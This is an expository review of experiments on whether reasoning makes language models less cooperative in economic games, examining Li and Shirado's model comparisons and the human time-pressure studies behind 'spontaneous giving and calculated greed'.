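# Varying how much a language model reasons, to tell strategic calculation from willingness to cooperate

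## The games, the two explanations, and why comparing models cannot separate them

Language models are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text how to write replies to prompts. Since about 2023, researchers have had them play the simple games that economists use to study cooperation. In several of these experiments, models that reasoned step by step before choosing gave less to other players than models that answered immediately. One explanation is that the reasoning models are less disposed to cooperate. Another is that they are no less willing to cooperate, but are better at working out that giving is unprofitable under the games' rules.

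What we should expect from a model outside the experiment depends on which explanation is right. Cecilia Elena Tilli, in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, warns that cooperation can result from "strategic incompetence" and so give false reassurance. A model that gives because it doesn't understand the payoffs may stop once it, or a later version, does understand them. This reason for stopping doesn't apply to a model that already knows what it loses by giving, but the two models can earn the same score.

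### The public goods game and its relatives

In a public goods game, each player receives an endowment and decides how much to keep and how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among all the players, including any who put in nothing. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a version with four players who start with 100 points each. Each player either contributes all 100 or keeps all 100, without knowing what the others choose. The experimenter then doubles the pot and divides it equally among the four.

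Follow a single token. In the pot it becomes two, and each of the four players gets half a token. The contributor has given up 1 and gets back 0.5. That 0.5 is the game's return per token, the multiplier divided by the group size. The group as a whole has turned 1 into 2. What a player earns depends on how many of the other three contribute:

| Other players who contribute | Earnings from contributing | Earnings from keeping |
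|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | 200 | 250 |

Keeping earns 50 more than contributing in every row, so a player who cares only about their own earnings does not need to guess what the others will do. But four such players end with 100 each, while four contributors would end with 200 each. The 250 in the last row is what a player earns by free-riding, which means keeping one's endowment while sharing in what others contribute.

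Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, give the general formula, which in slightly simplified notation is:

earnings = (e − c) + (m × C) / N

Here e is the endowment, c the player's own contribution, C the sum of everyone's contributions, m the multiplier and N the number of players. Raising c by one token lowers the first part by 1 and raises the second by m/N. If m is smaller than N, the contributor loses on each token, so contributing nothing is the Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If m is larger than 1, each token contributed adds more to the group's total than it takes away, so the group earns most when everyone contributes everything. The game is a dilemma when both conditions hold, and its severity varies between studies. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used seven players and a multiplier of 1.6,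 which returns only about 0.23 tokens to the contributor per token contributed when all seven share one pot.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In Li and Shirado's version, each player has 100 points and either keeps them or gives them to the partner, who receives 200.

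In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give to a partner who starts with nothing and makes no decisions. The giver loses exactly what the partner gains, so choosing an amount takes almost no calculation.

All three games can be one-shot, with no later consequences, or repeated with the same partners. In a repeated game, even a player who thinks only of their own earnings can have good reason to contribute, because doing so may persuade others to contribute later. Li and Shirado's one-shot prompts end by describing "future interaction" as uncertain, so a model that takes the phrase literally also has some reason to start by contributing.

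### How a model comes to reason more or less

A trained model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers (often billions) that training adjusted. The weights stay the same from one use to the next, but the text the model works from changes. The model writes its reply piece by piece, and each new piece depends on the prompt and everything it has written so far.

This is why a chain of thought, the intermediate text a model writes before its answer, can alter that answer. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes it as steps or explanations generated while solving a problem. If a model first writes out the 50 and the 100 from the table above, it has the comparison available when it chooses. It can't do this if it must name an option at once.

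Any capable language model will produce a chain of thought if the prompt asks for one. Developers train a reasoning model to produce a long one by default. One example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Its developers used reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, to draw out long-form reasoning, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026).

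Reasoning effort is how much a model reasons before it answers, and experimenters can set it in several ways. Li and Shirado prompted GPT-4o, an ordinary OpenAI model, to write a fixed number of reasoning steps. They also turned on the "extended thinking" setting in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and set a budget of 6,144 tokens for the reasoning. Tokens here are the small units of text that a model reads and writes, not the tokens in the game. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, at its low, medium and high settings.

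### Disposition and calculation

A cooperative disposition here means a tendency to give up something to benefit others, whether or not one expects a return. Strategic calculation means working out which action gives the player the best outcome, given the rules and what others may do. For example, two players in a repeated game may both contribute in the first round, one because it benefits the group and the other because it expects the others to reciprocate.

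Research on cooperation among AI systems already makes a similar distinction. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses cooperative dispositions separately from cooperative capabilities, and the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities* separates what a system can do from what it tends to do. But the Foundation's idea of cooperativeness is broader than the disposition defined here. It means reaching mutually beneficial outcomes without letting others exploit you, which the Foundation distinguishes from pure altruism, such as always cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma. A weak disposition in the narrower sense used here is therefore not necessarily a defect.

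A single choice does not show how capable a model is of strategic calculation or how willing it is to cooperate. Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, compare such properties to fragility. A glass is fragile because of what would happen if something struck it, so one measures its fragility by varying the force while keeping the glass the same. In the paper's notation, the probability of a behaviour v is p(v | π, θ), where π describes the situation and θ describes the system. A capability shows in how behaviour changes as the task gets harder, and a propensity in how it changes as the incentives change. A contribution rate from one public goods prompt measures behaviour in only one situation, so it reflects both how hard the payoffs are to work out and how much the model is inclined to give.

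### Equal dispositions, unequal scores

An invented example shows how far this can mislead. Suppose a model gives regardless of the payoffs in a share d of trials, which is its disposition. In the remaining trials, it tries to pick the option that pays best. It succeeds with probability s, its skill at calculation, and gives by mistake when it fails. Its cooperation score is then d + (1 − d)(1 − s).

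| Invented model | Disposition (d) | Skill, public goods game | Score, public goods game | Skill, prisoner's dilemma | Score, prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 80% | 44% | 90% | 37% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 79% | 40% | 72% |
| C | 50% | 80% | 60% | 90% | 55% |

Models A and B have the same disposition, but B scores 35 points higher in both games because it is worse at playing them. Model C is more disposed to give than B but scores lower. The example assumes that mistakes lead models to give more. That is plausible for models whose training rewards prosocial answers, and Li and Shirado tentatively use such training to explain why models that do not reason are generous. A model whose mistakes led it to keep more would produce the opposite pattern.

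Agreement between games does not show that language models differ in disposition, though it might for people. *Extending the Cooperative Phenotype*, a study of more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States, found cooperative behaviour stable across settings and over time, and took this as support for a general predisposition to be prosocial. *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study* put the same subjects through ten situations and found that different aspects of cooperativeness go together within a person. But if twenty language models like A and B all have d at 30%, and skill rises from each to the next in both games, the two games will rank the models identically even though they all have the same disposition.

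Skills do rise together in real models. *Benchmark correlations*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks (standard tests of model ability), and 0.68 when the two tests come from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. Epoch AI adds that comparing models released years apart inflates these figures, since a much newer model beats a much older one at nearly everything. In a second analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, a single dimension of general capability accounts for about half the variation in scores. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, found that around half of the AI safety benchmarks they examined also closely track general capability, even though those benchmarks aim to measure something else.

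None of this proves that capability drives cooperation scores in any particular study, and some evidence suggests otherwise. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) compared eight models in groups of ten agents and found almost no correlation (r = 0.16) between performance on a shared task and general capability, measured by people's votes in head-to-head comparisons of chatbots. The weaker o3-mini reached 50% of the best possible result, and the stronger o3 only 17%. With only eight models, however, the 95% interval around that correlation runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8. The agents also gave up nothing by helping, so unlike in a public goods game, better calculation gave them no reason to hold back.

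*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) covers 25 models and is harder to dismiss. The company that made a model explained more of the variation in cooperation and trust than the model's size, reasoning capability or generation did. For instance, Anthropic's models offered 40 to 50 per cent of the endowment in ultimatum games, where the partner can refuse the split, while OpenAI's newest models offered less. This suggests that training, rather than capability, is the main confound, so comparing two models still can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

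Researchers try to reduce the problem by pairing models from one company. Li and Shirado set GPT-4o against o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and assumed from the close release dates that the two share foundations in training data and algorithms. Even if they do, o1 went through further training to make it reason. The pair therefore differs in weights, in general ability and in how much text comes before the answer, and any of the three could lower giving. Hariri and colleagues make the same complaint about comparisons of reasoning models in general: two trained models may differ at once in what their training rewarded, in their style of reasoning and in how much computation they use. (The Claude 3.7 Sonnet pair in Li and Shirado's study escapes part of this objection, since extended thinking is a switch on one model.)

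A same-model comparison removes the differences in training. The experimenter gives one model with fixed weights the same game in the same words many times, changes only the reasoning effort, and compares how often the model gives. Training alone cannot explain a difference between conditions, because the weights are the same in all of them. The design's main limit is that a model's capability can change while its weights stay fixed. *Thinking Machines* (2025), a survey of mathematical reasoning in language models, describes techniques that improve a model's performance at the time of use without altering its parameters. Hariri and colleagues argue that reasoning belongs to the full system, including the budget and prompt, rather than to the weights alone. On their view, one model at two levels of effort is two systems that share their weights. More reasoning lets the model use more capability.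 Suppose model B in the invented table reasoned until its skill in the public goods game rose from 30% to 80%. Its score would fall from 79% to 44%, and the experimenter could correctly attribute the fall to reasoning, even though the model's disposition had stayed at 30%.

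## Experiments in which language models that reason gave less

Li and Shirado's paper takes its title from a 2012 study by David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak, in which people who decided quickly gave more than people who took longer. Li and Shirado, both at Carnegie Mellon University, tested whether language models show the same pattern in three experiments. In the first, they prompted a single model to reason before it chose. In the second, they compared models with and without built-in reasoning. In the third, they put models into groups that played for ten rounds.

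### Prompting GPT-4o to reason

The first experiment used a one-shot public goods game in which each of four players contributes or keeps 100 points. GPT-4o played it 100 times in each condition. When it answered in a single step, it contributed in 96% of trials.

Li and Shirado then told GPT-4o to write a fixed number of reasoning steps before naming an option, and prompted it again whenever it wrote the wrong number. Its contribution rate fell by roughly 60% with five or six steps and was 33% with fifteen, so almost all of the fall came within the first six steps. We would expect this if the model needs only a few steps to compare the payoffs, but any other cause that takes effect early would produce the same curve.

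The content of the steps matters as well as their number. In one five-step trial, GPT-4o clarified its objective, worked out what would follow from contributing its points and then from keeping them, compared the two, and finished by allowing for uncertainty and "maximizing self-interest". (Li and Shirado's earlier draft has "ensure self-interest".) The middle steps are strategic calculation, but the last one sets a goal. The prompt didn't instruct the model to care only about its own points, and it could have compared the outcomes for the group instead. So this chain may have changed what the model was trying to achieve as well as how well it understood the payoffs. Li and Shirado don't report how often such steps appeared, but other researchers could count them in the released data.

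The researchers also tried a technique called reflection, in which they showed GPT-4o its first answer and told it to reflect on that answer, consider the outcomes and respond again. GPT-4o's contribution rate fell by 57.7%. This must be a proportional fall, from about 96% to about 41%, because with 100 trials per condition a fall in percentage points would be a whole number.

Part of that fall could come from the request to reconsider. When a model's first answer is nearly always to contribute, almost any change is a switch to keeping. A model that tends to change its answer when asked to reconsider would therefore show the same fall, even if its reasoning were no better. One way to check would be to ask for reflection in a game where the model's first answer is usually to keep.

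### Five pairs of models

In the second experiment, Li and Shirado compared five pairs of models. In each pair, one model reasons at length before answering and the other does not. Each model played each game 100 times.

Three of the pairs compare two different models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1.

Comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking keeps the model the same. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025), Anthropic's announcement of the feature, explains that the setting gives "the very same model" more time.

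The fifth pair is Alibaba's Qwen3-30B with and without thinking. The two probably share weights too, though some doubt remains because Li and Shirado give the model's name only as "Qwen3-30B". The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a training stage that combines both modes in one model, and *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) lists Qwen3-30B-A3B among the models that have both. To turn thinking off, the software inserts an empty thinking passage at the start of the reply, and the model has learned to answer directly after it.

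In the table, the dictator game column shows the average number of points given out of 100. The columns for the other two games show how many times the model cooperated in 100 trials. The first figure in each cell is for the model without built-in reasoning, or with it turned off.

| Pair | Weights | Dictator game | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | Different | 49.6 → 42.0 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
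| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | Different | 47.3 → 29.7 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | Different | 48.8 → 27.6 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | Same | 41.0 → 32.1 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking off → on | Probably the same | 50.0 → 9.9 | 100 → 0 | 64 → 0 |

The reasoning version gave less in all fifteen comparisons. The drop could only be small in DeepSeek's prisoner's dilemma, because V3, the version without reasoning, cooperated in only 3 of 100 trials. V3 is therefore an exception to the idea that models are generous until they reason, although it gave away nearly half its points in the dictator game.

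### What the same-model pairs add

If Qwen3-30B's two modes share weights, extra reasoning can have a very large effect in one model and a small one in another. Turning on thinking took Qwen's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma from 100 trials to none, while Claude's contributions fell by only 6 points when its weights stayed the same. Contributions fell by 76 points between GPT-4o and o1 and by 98 between the two Gemini models. The Qwen result makes it hard to conclude from the other three comparisons that most of the effect comes from training.

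The drops in Claude's cooperation rate in the two games with a yes-or-no choice are small and could plausibly be due to chance. Li and Shirado report both as significant at the 5% level, but their test is only approximate when rates are close to 100%. Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such lopsided counts, gives p-values of about 0.06 for the public goods game and 0.12 for the prisoner's dilemma. The evidence from the dictator game is much stronger. Claude's average gift fell by about 9 points, and the gifts varied little enough between trials that chance is a very unlikely explanation.

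The switch may also have changed Claude's reasoning less than it seems to. Li and Shirado don't report how much of its thinking budget Claude used, and Anthropic notes that on mathematics problems the model generally stops before it reaches its limit. With thinking off, nothing in the prompts prevented a model from working through the payoffs in its visible reply, and Li and Shirado acknowledge that models without built-in reasoning sometimes write answers that look reasoned. If Claude did some of this, the experiment compared more reasoning with less, and the effect of going from none to some could be larger.

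The dictator game needs almost no calculation, yet Claude gave less with thinking on, and Qwen's average gift dropped from 50 points to about 10. Better calculation is therefore a poor explanation for the smaller gifts. Reasoning may have led the models to put more weight on their own points. It may also have changed how they understood the task, for example by leading them to treat it as an economics problem with a correct answer.

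o1's results in the same game look quite different. It gave nothing in 16 trials, and its average and spread are exactly what they would be if it had split the points equally in the other 84. So o1 usually shared half its points when the partner had no decision to make, although it contributed in only 20 public goods games. A general unwillingness to give doesn't explain that contrast. Better calculation might, but so might a reluctance to contribute when others may free-ride. The games also differ in what they allow, since a player in this public goods game must contribute everything or nothing.

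Even when the weights are fixed, training can affect the comparison, because developers can train a model's thinking and non-thinking modes differently. Anthropic did not apply its usual character training to Claude's thought process, and says that the thinking can therefore read as more detached than its normal replies. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on a mixture of examples with and without thinking. Turning thinking on makes a model reason more, but it also makes the model produce a kind of text that its developer trained differently. If that text expresses less concern for other people, giving could fall even when the reasoning reveals nothing new about the payoffs.

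### Punishing selfish players

Li and Shirado also used three games in which the model can give up points to punish selfish behaviour. In the ultimatum game, a partner offers part of 100 points, and the model states the lowest offer it would accept. If it refuses an offer, both players get nothing. In second-party punishment, the model has given points to a partner who gave nothing in return, and it can give up 6 points to take 30 from that partner. In third-party punishment, it can do the same to a player who took points from someone else.

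Reasoning versions punished less in the second-party game in all five pairs, but the other two games gave mixed results. In the third-party game, o1 punished in 59 trials, compared with 98 for GPT-4o, and the reasoning versions of Gemini and Qwen also punished less. DeepSeek's R1 and Claude with extended thinking punished in all 100 trials, slightly more often than their non-reasoning counterparts. Both also demanded higher offers than their counterparts in the ultimatum game, where R1's minimum was about 22 points and V3's was 10.

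In a one-shot game, a player who wants only points would accept any offer above zero and would never spend points to punish someone on a stranger's behalf. Claude with extended thinking gave slightly less in the cooperation games, but it rejected some offers above zero and sometimes spent points on such punishment. Reasoning therefore did not make it a player that only maximises its own earnings.

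### Ten rounds with the same partners

A model that keeps its points in a single round may just be playing well. In their third experiment, Li and Shirado tested what happened when the same players met repeatedly. They formed groups of four from GPT-4o and o1 in every proportion, and ran 100 groups of each kind for ten rounds. After each round, the models learned what the others had chosen and that they would play again with the same group, but not how many rounds there would be.

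Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. These figures appear to be gains above the 4,000 points that a group would have if all four players kept everything for ten rounds, because a group's full earnings couldn't be lower than that. If so, GPT-4o groups achieved almost all of the 4,000 points that a group could gain by cooperating, and o1 groups achieved less than a fifth. With the initial 4,000 included, the totals are about 7,900 and 4,700, which is still a large difference but much smaller than the fivefold gap between the published figures.

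In mixed groups, o1 at first earned more than its GPT-4o partners because it shared in their contributions while keeping its own points. This advantage didn't last, as GPT-4o contributed less over the rounds, and its contributions fell faster in groups with more o1 players. o1 contributed a little more when it had GPT-4o partners. In groups with two of each model, cooperation began at 57.5% and settled below 50%.

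The early lead fits the idea that o1 is better at working out which choices earn more points. Its results in groups of only o1 players are harder to explain that way. Players didn't know whether another round would follow, but from the second round onwards the game had already repeated, so a player thinking ahead might have contributed in case there were more rounds and the others followed its example. Yet contributions stayed at about 20%. If an o1 player expects the other three to keep their points whatever it does, however, its best choice is to keep its own too. The low rate could therefore come from a correct judgement about its partners or from a failure to consider that more rounds might follow, and we can't tell which from the earnings alone.

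### How Li and Shirado interpret their results

Li and Shirado conclude that reasoning leads models to favour individual rationality over the good of the group. They argue that these models' reasoning skills do not extend to "social intelligence", the ability to reach good outcomes through dealing with others. They suggest that the cause may be how developers build reasoning models. Many of the standard tests resemble exams or board games, in which success means doing better than others, and a model trained on such tasks may also try to outdo others in games where everyone can gain. They did not test this suggestion in any of their three experiments.

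Li and Shirado do not conclude that reasoning models are purely selfish. In further trials, o1 contributed somewhat more often when its endowment was larger. A player interested only in its own points would have no reason to do this, because keeping points earns more at any endowment. Their earlier draft also raises the possibility that the reverse might happen, with a model quickly spotting the benefit of free-riding and finding the case for cooperating only after longer thought.

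They list the use of English only and the simplicity of the games among their limitations. They also mention that an option's position can bias models towards it, and recommend that future studies shuffle the options. This could matter a good deal, because their prompts always listed cooperation as Option A. A model that picks the first option when it doesn't reason would look generous, and reasoning would appear to make it greedier. But position can't explain all the results. GPT-4o chose Option A in only 13 of 100 second-party punishment games, and the dictator game has no lettered options.

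### Other comparisons, and newer models

Other studies that report less giving among models that reason better have mostly compared different models. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, for example, found that reasoning models free-rode in repeated public goods games. *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* compares Qwen2.5-7B with Llama3-8B in a game where the group must contribute for some time before anyone gets a return. The Qwen players drifted into free-riding and the project stalled, while the Llama players reached the profitable stage. The study attributes this to Qwen's stronger reasoning. But the two models come from different companies, and the experimenters did not vary how much either one reasoned, so differences in training could explain the result just as well.

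*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) compared newer models with older ones and found that the newer models did not give less overall. The researchers used the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking as a metaphor for the two generations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o represented fast thinking, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 represented slow thinking. Each model played a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against a scripted partner. The researchers varied the partner's reputation, its strategy and its facial expressions after each round.

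Claude cooperated in 56.8% of rounds in the older generation and 56.7% in the newer one. The rate for OpenAI's models rose from 42.9% to 54.4%. The newer models cooperated in 91% of rounds with a generous partner and in 18% with an exploitative one. An overall cooperation rate doesn't show this difference, or how the models differed in the last round, which resembles a one-shot game because nothing follows it. With generous partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in all 90 last rounds and GPT-5.2 in none. Among the older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in all 351 last rounds and GPT-4o in 252 of 351.

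Misunderstanding the payoffs is unlikely to explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept cooperating. de Melo and colleagues also gave the models a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does. The newer models all cooperated every time, while the older ones did so about 60% of the time. The researchers point out that the harmony game is an easy test, but the result suggests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 could both compare payoffs and still behaved differently from each other when cooperating earned less than defecting. This agrees with the 25-model comparison described earlier, in which the company that made a model explained more about how much the model cooperated than its reasoning capability did.

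The study can't isolate the effect of reasoning because, as De Melo and colleagues acknowledge, the generations also differ in their training data, scale, safety tuning and use of human feedback. When they turned the newer models' thinking to its minimum, the models still cooperated in every round of the harmony game but one, which suggests that part of the improvement came from training. The researchers also asked the newer models to explain every decision, but collected the older models' explanations in separate runs because asking for an explanation can change behaviour. They call for an experiment that turns thinking on and off in one fixed model, ideally at several levels.

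Such an experiment would need to use current models, since those in Li and Shirado's study date from 2024 and the first half of 2025 and have been superseded. Anthropic's documentation now covers Claude 5 and later models, on which thinking is on by default. Newer models may also no longer start from the high cooperation rates seen in 2025. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas whether or not reasoning is enabled. A researcher who repeated the GPT-4o test on such a model might find that, even without reasoning, it cooperates too rarely for reasoning to lower the rate further.

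## The human experiments behind "spontaneous giving and calculated greed"

In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (*Nature*, 2012), Rand, Greene and Nowak reported ten studies of people playing economic games. They asked whether people are selfish by default and cooperate only through self-control, or cooperate by default and become more selfish when they reflect.

The question comes from dual-process theory, which treats a decision as a competition between fast, automatic intuition and slow, effortful deliberation. A driver brakes by intuition when the car ahead stops suddenly, but deliberates over which car to buy. The theory doesn't predict which kind of thinking makes people more generous, so researchers have to test that with experiments.

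### Ten studies and two kinds of evidence

The main game was a one-shot public goods game with four players and a multiplier of 2, as in Li and Shirado's version, except that each player could contribute any part of their 40 cents. Most participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, but one study used college students in a laboratory.

Some of the evidence is correlational. Rand, Greene and Nowak recorded how long people took to decide and found that those who decided faster gave more. They found the same pattern in data from other games, including prisoner's dilemmas. But Cone and Rand (2014) point out in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* that decisions involving conflict take longer, whichever kind of thinking produces them. Someone who is sure they want to share can therefore decide quickly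 without relying on intuition.

The experiments avoid this problem by assigning people to conditions at random. Participants under time pressure had to decide within 10 seconds, while those in the delay condition had to wait at least 10 seconds and think carefully. People gave more under time pressure, both online and in the laboratory. In the laboratory, the difference was about 15 percentage points of the endowment among participants who kept to the time limits, and about 9 points among everyone assigned to the two conditions.

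In the online study, 48% of participants under time pressure took longer than the 10 seconds allowed (Isler, Maule and Starmer, 2018, *Is intuition really cooperative?*), so the choice of whom to count matters. If slow deciders also tend to give less, removing them from the time-pressure group alone will raise its average even if the pressure had no effect. Researchers trying to replicate the result later disagreed about whether to exclude people who missed the deadline.

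Another experiment used a writing task instead of a deadline. Before playing, some participants described a time when intuition had served them well or careful reasoning had served them badly. Others described the reverse. People whose stories favoured intuition gave more. Both groups included stories with good and bad outcomes, so a difference in mood is not an obvious explanation.

Misunderstanding was common in these games. Isler and colleagues report that 45.6% of participants in the online time-limit study wrongly identified the contribution that would earn the most for themselves, for the group, or both. Difficulty with the arithmetic can't fully explain this, because the instructions in Cone and Rand's version stated that "you personally lose money on contributing", and 27.3% of participants still gave the wrong answer about their own earnings.

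### Why quick decisions might be generous

Rand and his co-authors explain the results with the social heuristics hypothesis, a heuristic being a rule of thumb. In daily life, people usually meet the same partners again, have reputations to protect and can expect punishment if they cheat. Cooperation therefore tends to benefit them, and it becomes a habit. They bring this habit to an anonymous one-shot game, where cooperation no longer benefits them. Deliberation lets them notice the difference and adjust.

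On this account, a quick gift in a laboratory game may come from a habit that served the giver's own interests elsewhere, rather than from concern for the other players. A person can give by habit without expecting a return in the game, and this looks just like the cooperative disposition defined earlier.

The hypothesis also predicts that time pressure shouldn't make people more generous if they can't trust those around them, because they have less reason to learn a cooperative habit. It should also have less effect on people who have played many one-shot games, since they have had the chance to learn that giving loses money there. Some early evidence supported both predictions. In the 2012 studies, people who decided faster gave more only if they trusted the people they dealt with in daily life, and the writing task affected only people new to such experiments.

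*Reflection does not undermine self-interested prosociality* (Rand and Kraft-Todd, 2014) tested the two predictions together on 963 American online workers. Among those who played the usual game, with a multiplier of 2, time pressure had no overall effect. For a participant with previous experience and average trust, the published regression implies a contribution of about 23 cents out of 40 with time to think and 22 under pressure. But among newcomers with above-median trust, time pressure raised contributions by 11.7 cents (p = 0.023).

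This result matches the prediction but depends on few people. Only 15% of the full sample were newcomers, so the main analysis of this game, which covered 395 people, probably included about 60 newcomers, not all of them trusting. The fitted regression implies that the most trusting newcomers would contribute about 45 cents under pressure, which is impossible because they had only 40. It also implies that pressure made the least trusting newcomers give much less, whereas the hypothesis predicts no change.

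Experiments that change people's experience give more direct evidence that habits carry over. Rand and Kraft-Todd describe one in which participants first played either long repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where cooperation paid, or short ones, where it didn't. The length of the games affected their behaviour in later one-shot games, but only if they tended to rely on heuristics. Cone and Rand tried to make a familiar game feel new by describing it as a competition. Time pressure raised giving in this version but not in the usual one.

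### A model of when cooperative habits evolve

The hypothesis needs an explanation for why someone would keep a habit that sometimes loses money. Bear and Rand (2016), in *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation*, offer one using an evolutionary model in which strategies that earn more become more common over time.

Agents in the model play prisoner's dilemmas. *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation*, a later study that adapts a model of this kind, describes the rules. Each game is repeated indefinitely with probability p and is otherwise one-shot and anonymous. An agent can either defect throughout or play tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's previous move. An agent acting on intuition must use the same strategy in both types of game, while one that deliberates learns which type it is in and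 can choose accordingly. Deliberating reduces the agent's payoff by an amount that varies from one decision to the next, and each agent has a maximum reduction it will accept.

Suppose an agent loses 1 by cooperating and its partner gains 4. In a one-shot game, an agent that cooperates by habit loses 1. In a repeated game, two agents playing tit-for-tat earn 3 each per round, while an agent that always defects against tit-for-tat earns almost nothing on average. Habitual cooperation and habitual defection are therefore each a mistake in one type of game, and the expected loss from each depends on how common that type is. In the table, the partner plays tit-for-tat in repeated games.

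| Share of games that are repeated (p) | Expected loss from cooperating by habit, 1 − p | Expected loss from defecting by habit, 3p | Better habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.30 | Defect |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.75 | Equal |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.50 | Cooperate |
| 80% | 0.20 | 2.40 | Cooperate |

An agent with the cooperative habit gains from deliberation only when the game is one-shot. The expected gain is 1 − p, so the agent should deliberate whenever doing so reduces its payoff by less than that. If this reduction is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and half of all games are repeated, the agent deliberates half the time. It then cooperates in every repeated game and in half of the one-shot games. If 80% of games are repeated, it deliberates only 20% of the time and cooperates in 80% of one-shot games. Agents whose games are usually repeated therefore deliberate less and cooperate more in one-shot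 games.

Bear and Rand found that evolution favoured only two kinds of agent across many environments. Agents that defect by intuition and don't deliberate win when repeated games are rare, while agents that cooperate by intuition and use deliberation to switch to defection in one-shot games win when repeated games are common enough. Even then, habitual defection can persist, because a single cooperator among defectors finds nobody to reciprocate, so habitual cooperation needs some chance variation to get started.

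A third kind of agent seems possible, one that defects by habit but deliberates in order to cooperate in repeated games. It fails in Bear and Rand's model because deliberating helps it only if its partner has also deliberated. Suppose 20% of games are repeated and these agents deliberate in half of their decisions. The expected gain from deliberating is 0.2 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.3, so they should deliberate only when the cost is below 0.3, which is 30% of the time. That lowers the gain to 0.18, so they deliberate even less, and this continues until they stop deliberating. When more than a third of games are repeated, deliberation becomes more common instead, but then so many partners cooperate that a cooperative habit does better.

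This depends on deliberation costs being spread evenly, as *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) points out. With other distributions, habitual defectors who deliberate in order to cooperate can also evolve. For example, suppose deliberation is almost free in half of all decisions and costs 1 in the rest, and 30% of games are repeated. If everyone defects by habit and deliberates only when it is almost free, deliberating in the other half as well would gain an agent 0.3 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.45, less than the cost of 1. Cooperating by habit in that half would also gain 0.45, but it would lose 0.7 in one-shot games, so these agents have no reason to change. The evolutionary argument alone can't establish that human intuition is cooperative.

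### When deliberation should leave giving alone

In Bear and Rand's model, deliberation lowers cooperation only when cooperating isn't in the agent's interest. An agent that deliberates and finds that it is in a repeated game with a cooperative partner keeps cooperating. The social heuristics hypothesis had already led to the same prediction, which Rand and Kraft-Todd tested by changing the payoffs of a one-shot game instead of repeating the game.

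They raised the multiplier to 6 for some of their participants. With four players, each cent contributed returned 1.5 cents to the contributor, so giving everything was best for the individual as well as the group. If deliberation lowers giving because people notice that it costs them money, more time to think should not lower giving here. Giving should still fall if deliberation makes people avoid extreme choices or feel less warmly towards strangers.

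Time to think made almost no difference. The regression implies that a participant with previous experience and average trust would contribute about 37 of 40 cents in both conditions. Although contributions were close to the maximum, deliberation could still have lowered them a lot. The comparison between the two games is less conclusive, because with a multiplier of 2, time pressure affected only trusting newcomers.

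Many people also failed to see that the dilemma had gone. With the multiplier at 6, 41.1% gave the wrong answer about which contribution would earn them the most, compared with 20.0% when it was 2. Rand and Kraft-Todd excluded people who failed either comprehension question from their main analysis, but found a similar difference between the games when they included everyone. Those who failed gave about 8 cents less than others when giving paid and about 4 cents more when it didn't. Confusion made people look selfish in the first case and generous in the second, which researchers could not have seen from one game alone.

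### How far the comparison with language models goes

Time pressure is only a proxy for less deliberation in people, because response times don't show how much someone deliberated. Cone and Rand's participants took a median of 9 seconds under pressure and 21 seconds with a delay, and 36% of those under pressure missed the deadline. But someone can weigh up the payoffs in 9 seconds, or think about something else during a delay. Participants could also have deliberated before the clock started, since they read the instructions at their own pace.

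An experimenter can set how much reasoning a language model writes, measure it in every trial and check whether the model complied, as Li and Shirado did with GPT-4o. The model can also answer the same question hundreds of times without remembering earlier trials, whereas a person who plays again has learned something from the earlier games.

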